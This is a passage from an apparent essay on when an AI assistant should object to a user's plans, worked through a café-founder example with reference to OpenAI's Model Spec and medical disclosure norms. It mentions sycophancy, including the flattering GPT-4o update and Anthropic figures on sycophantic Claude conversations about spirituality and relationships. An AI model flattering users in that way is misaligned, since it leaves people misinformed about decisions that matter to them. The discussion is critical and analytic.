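The table covers the missing tax and Maya's attitude to security separately because the same difference can strengthen the case for candour about one and weaken it for the other.

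| How the AI differs | Case for mentioning the tax | Case for volunteering a view on security |
|---|---|---|
| It can't examine her | Little change | Weaker |
| It has no licence, and liability is less settled | Little change | Weaker |
| It has no established professional duty of care | Weaker in law | Weaker |
| Its developer profits from pleasing her | Stronger | Stronger |
| It may never talk to her again | Stronger | Weaker |
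| It advises millions of people | Stronger | Weaker |
| She can easily leave | Stronger | Stronger |

A doctor can order tests, read old records and notice that a patient looks frightened. An AI usually has only what the user types or uploads, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model rarely knows the user's full situation. The missing information matters a good deal for security, though little for the tax.

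A patient who gets negligent advice can sue the doctor or complain to a regulator, so the doctor has a lot to lose even when giving a recommendation without explaining it. An AI has no licence, and courts have had much less time to work out when its developer should pay for bad advice. Maya therefore has less reason to rely on an unexplained recommendation from an AI, though she can still check a claim about tax. Fear of lawsuits could also lead a developer to attach warnings to every plan, and Maya then couldn't tell from a warning whether hers was unusually risky.

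Since *Montgomery*, British doctors have had a legal duty to disclose material risks. OpenAI set a similar standard for its models in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants them to behave. Under that standard, a model lies by omission if it deliberately withholds anything that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth" (OpenAI, 2025). The missing tax would qualify. But patients can enforce a doctor's duty in court, while OpenAI wrote its own standard and can change it.

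Money can distort advice from both doctors and AI. A surgeon paid by the operation gains when patients choose surgery, and a company that sells subscriptions gains when its AI pleases users. OpenAI has committed to training models for users' benefit, not for revenue, but such commitments need testing. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, but there were no specific pre-release tests for sycophancy, as Steven Adler points out in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. Commercial pressure on AI companies favours agreement, so the case for an explicit rule of candour is stronger for AI than for doctors.

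A family doctor can save a minor worry for the next appointment, but the AI can't count on another conversation. Even within a very long one, ChatGPT may lose the earliest messages without the user knowing. The AI should therefore mention the tax now. The lack of a shared history has the opposite effect on security, where the AI is more like an acquaintance than an old friend.

An AI advises many more people than a doctor does, so repeating an omission does more harm, and giving them all the same opinion about values is more worrying. This scale also lets developers test two ways of raising an objection on thousands of consenting users, which no single doctor can do.

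Finally, Maya can end a chat more easily than a hospital patient can walk out on her doctor, so the AI can disagree with less risk of pressuring her. Leaving is harder for someone who confides in the same AI every night. Maya can also start a new conversation, leave out the savings and get the approval she wanted, which is a good reason for the AI to keep its objections short.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

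OpenAI published the eighth version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement where their instructions run out. The new text addresses the danger this poses to autonomy. In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces that person's judgement with its own, "risking paternalism or worse". It also warns against the opposite fault of following instructions too literally or seeking immediate approval.

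OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think again. If she is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that she might regret it. But it must not privately treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. The AI may guess that Maya would want a larger reserve on reflection, provided it tells her so and lets her correct it. Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI réorganise son Model Spec* (2026) describes a related rule for memory, under which users should be able to see and easily change the assumptions a model draws from past conversations.

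The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives the example of a user who once asked the AI not to let her order sweets on impulse and now asks it to order a lava cake. Placing the order without comment would ignore her earlier request, and refusing outright would take that request too far. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether she is making a deliberate exception or would rather wait a little before deciding.

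The October 2025 version had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", which required the model not to change its factual claims to suit the user's opinion, and to act as "a firm sounding board" when asked for criticism. It ruled out even white lies. Users could switch these defaults off only by explicit instruction, so a model was not supposed to infer from Maya's excitement that she wanted flattery. The 2026 version keeps this approach to objectivity. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because they seem to want to hear it.

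The guidance on human agency has changed more. In 2025, OpenAI protected agency mainly by restraining the model. A section headed "Don't have an agenda" prohibited steering users, including by selective emphasis, and described forming opinions as a core part of autonomy. One example, about a big life decision, treated it as wrong for the model to tell a user that merely asking the question showed things were over. The 2026 version also aims to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act. For example, if a user wants to learn a skill but asks the AI to do the work, the AI should briefly explain the trade-off and let her choose. It must not turn her request into an unwanted lecture.

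These aims can conflict. To raise overlooked consequences, the model has to decide which ones matter, which is a kind of selective emphasis. OpenAI's 2025 guidance also called for different responses to Maya's question about whether she was risking too much, depending on how the model read it. If it was a request for criticism, the model should give a frank assessment, but if it was a question about a big life decision, the model should help her think without answering for her.

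Mowshowitz finds too few hard cases like this. He complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't show a model what to do when considerations conflict. He made much the same criticism of an earlier version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote in March 2026 that its examples often involve hard prompts near an important boundary.

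Mowshowitz's criticism fits the lava cake, where asking takes a few seconds and a mistake affects only one dessert. Suppose instead that Maya had told the AI never to let her spend her savings on impulse, and now says she has thought it over and must pay a deposit within the hour. Asking whether this is a deliberate exception would achieve little, because she has just said it is. OpenAI's example of a business plan for a tobacco company is more useful. It shows that the model should write the plan without demanding an ethical justification, but it doesn't show whether the model should speak up if the founder has forgotten the tax on cigarettes.

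Mowshowitz otherwise considers the new version close to the old one, which he calls solid. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the document, so users may not get the behaviour it describes.

### What should make disagreement stronger or weaker

The AI can add a fact, state a view, argue for it or refuse to help. The right choice depends first on whether the disagreement is about a fact or a value. The AI should state a fact in one plain sentence, but it should give reasons for a view about values and admit that others would disagree. It still shouldn't always agree with the user about values. In May 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted figures from Anthropic showing sycophantic behaviour in 38 per cent of Claude's guidance conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships. These were exceptions to the general pattern, and both subjects involve many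 questions that no one can settle by looking up a fact.

For factual objections, a rough calculation can combine the stakes with the AI's confidence. An objection is worth raising when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the objection is correct, *q* is the chance that the user will act on it if it is, *L* is the loss she would then avoid and *c* is the cost to her of hearing it. Suppose the AI is only 30 per cent sure that the tax is missing, since Maya may have included it under "wages". If there is a 50 per cent chance that she would fix the error, and fixing it would save her $3,000 in penalties and emergency borrowing, mentioning it is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × $3,000, or $450. Reading one sentence costs her far less than that.

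By the same calculation, an objection with a 1 per cent chance of being correct is worth $15, which might still justify a sentence. But twenty such objections would make the one about the tax easy to miss, so each does more harm as the list grows. The calculation doesn't work for the objection about security, because no fact makes it correct and the size of the loss depends on how much Maya would mind it.

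When an AI has low confidence, it should usually change its wording rather than stay silent. If it is 30 per cent confident that a forecast leaves out a tax, it can ask whether the tax is under "wages". At 95 per cent, it should say that the forecast leaves the tax out. In its 2025 guidance, OpenAI likewise told models to express uncertainty whenever it should affect what the user does, and to do so more explicitly when the stakes were high.

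When the AI should object depends partly on how easily the decision can be reversed. Maya can correct a forecast in minutes, but her employer may not take her back if she resigns, so the AI should raise its objections before she does. If she has asked it to write and send her resignation letter, it should confirm with her before sending it. High stakes also make the AI's own mistakes more harmful, so they justify a clearer warning and a more careful check, but they don't give it the right to override her.

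If Maya asks for an opinion, the AI should give its full view. If she asks only for a letter, it should mention the tax and say at most a sentence or two about security.

Harm to others justifies speaking up even when nobody has asked. If half the savings belong to Maya's partner, the AI should ask whether the partner has agreed to the withdrawal. If she asks for a message to hide the withdrawal, the AI can refuse to write it and still write her resignation letter.

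When signs of a crisis or impaired judgement suggest that someone may be in danger, an AI should argue less about her plan and do more to get her help from another person. It should not assume that her judgement is impaired just because her plan is unwise. English law likewise forbids doctors to infer incapacity from an unwise decision alone. Sleeplessness, a sudden change in character or talk of suicide would be better reasons for concern.

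### Maya's case, step by step

The following sequence adapts clinical practice to Maya's request for a resignation letter.

**1. Ask what matters to Maya.** The AI agrees to write the letter and asks Maya what she most wants from the café and what outcome she would most hate. In the prostate cancer study, urologists who rarely asked gave advice that had little to do with what the men wanted. The AI tells Maya she can skip the question, because withholding the letter until she answered would pressure her. She replies that she wants to run her own place and would hate to borrow from her family.

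**2. State the tax error plainly.** The AI tells her, "Your forecast leaves out a tax of about $900 a month." She has $21,000 in savings, and the forecast shows a $2,100 shortfall in a slow month, so she believes she could survive ten slow months. With the tax, the shortfall is $3,000 and the savings last seven. The AI should say this in the same message as its first question, because the error doesn't depend on what she values and she may not come back.

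**3. The AI offers its value judgement as a view, with reasons.** It says that it would keep part of the savings out of the café, because seven slow months would force her to choose between closing and borrowing from her family, which is the choice she most wants to avoid. It adds that many sensible owners would put everything in, and that she might lose the site if she waits to save more. Because the AI asked first, it can base its view on an aim she has stated instead of a general belief that people should be careful.

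**4. Invite a reply.** The AI asks whether it has missed anything. If Maya says her sister will cover the rent, it should recalculate and tell her its view has changed. If she says only that she has been over the numbers, it can reply, "I still can't find the tax, but it's your decision," and stop. It should return to the subject only if she asks, she seems to have misunderstood, or something relevant changes. The case of the man with the kidney stone shows the risk of continuing to press someone who has already answered.

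5. The AI should write the letter as clearly and as well as it would have if it had agreed with her.

#### If she has already heard the objection

Suppose Maya says her accountant and her partner both urged her to keep a reserve, and she has decided against it. The AI should skip the first and third steps, since repeating their advice would add little and might suggest that the AI doubts she listened to them. It should still mention the tax, because she could have heard their advice without learning that her forecast is wrong.

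If the AI pointed out the tax last week and the forecast hasn't changed, one reminder is enough. It can say the tax line is still missing and ask whether Maya left it out on purpose. The new Model Spec asks the model to distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred. Maya said she had decided against a reserve, but the AI would be inferring if it concluded that she didn't care about security. If the landlord has since raised the rent by a fifth, she made that decision using the old figures, and the AI has good reason to mention security once more.

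#### If her plan rests on a delusion

Suppose Maya writes that the café can't fail because a radio presenter has been sending her coded messages about where to open it. She hasn't slept for four days and wants to resign tonight. The AI should leave the tax for later and first ask whether she is safe and whether someone she trusts is with her. It should say calmly that it doesn't believe the presenter is sending her messages, and urge her to contact a doctor today, or emergency services if she is in immediate danger. It shouldn't ask how the code works, because that might help her elaborate the belief, and it shouldn't try to argue her out of it over dozens of messages.

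The AI should also decline to write Maya's resignation letter for now, tell her why, and offer to write a request for a few days' leave instead. That protects her job while she gets help, and she can still resign without the AI. Mill's bridge example partly justifies this, since Maya doesn't want to give up her job for messages that nobody sent, just as the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But the AI can't diagnose her from a few paragraphs, so it should not conclude too readily that she is deluded. If she had written only that she had prayed about the café and felt called to open it, the AI should follow the ordinary sequence.

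### Where the three positions would change the sequence

| Step | Defender of deferring | Defender of candour | Defender of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask what matters | Drop it, because she asked for a letter | Keep it short | Make it the main part of the conversation |
| State the tax error | Keep it to one sentence | Put it first | Keep it, then ask her to rework the forecast |
| Offer a view on security | Only if she asks | Offer it even if she hasn't asked | Replace it with an open question |
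| Invite a reply | Only about the tax | Answer her objections, then stop | Ask her for the best case against her plan |
| Write the letter | Straight away | Once she knows the AI disagrees | Once she has had a chance to reflect |

All three would tell Maya about the tax and then write the letter. They differ most over the third step. A defender of deferring would say she didn't ask for an opinion on how to live. A defender of candour would reply that the AI bases its opinion on her own wish not to borrow, and that hiding it assumes she can't cope with hearing it. A defender of questions would worry that she will adopt the AI's figure for a reserve without working out her own. Some defenders of questions would let the AI answer directly if she asked, but a strict follower of Lara and Deckers would still want it to withhold a verdict on a moral question.

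The sequence as a whole is untested in AI, and even in medicine the evidence for its steps is limited. An experiment comparing arguments for larger and smaller reserves could also test the disputed third step by including a group that heard no view. If people who heard a view chose reserves no better suited to their stated aims than people who heard none, the result would favor deferring.
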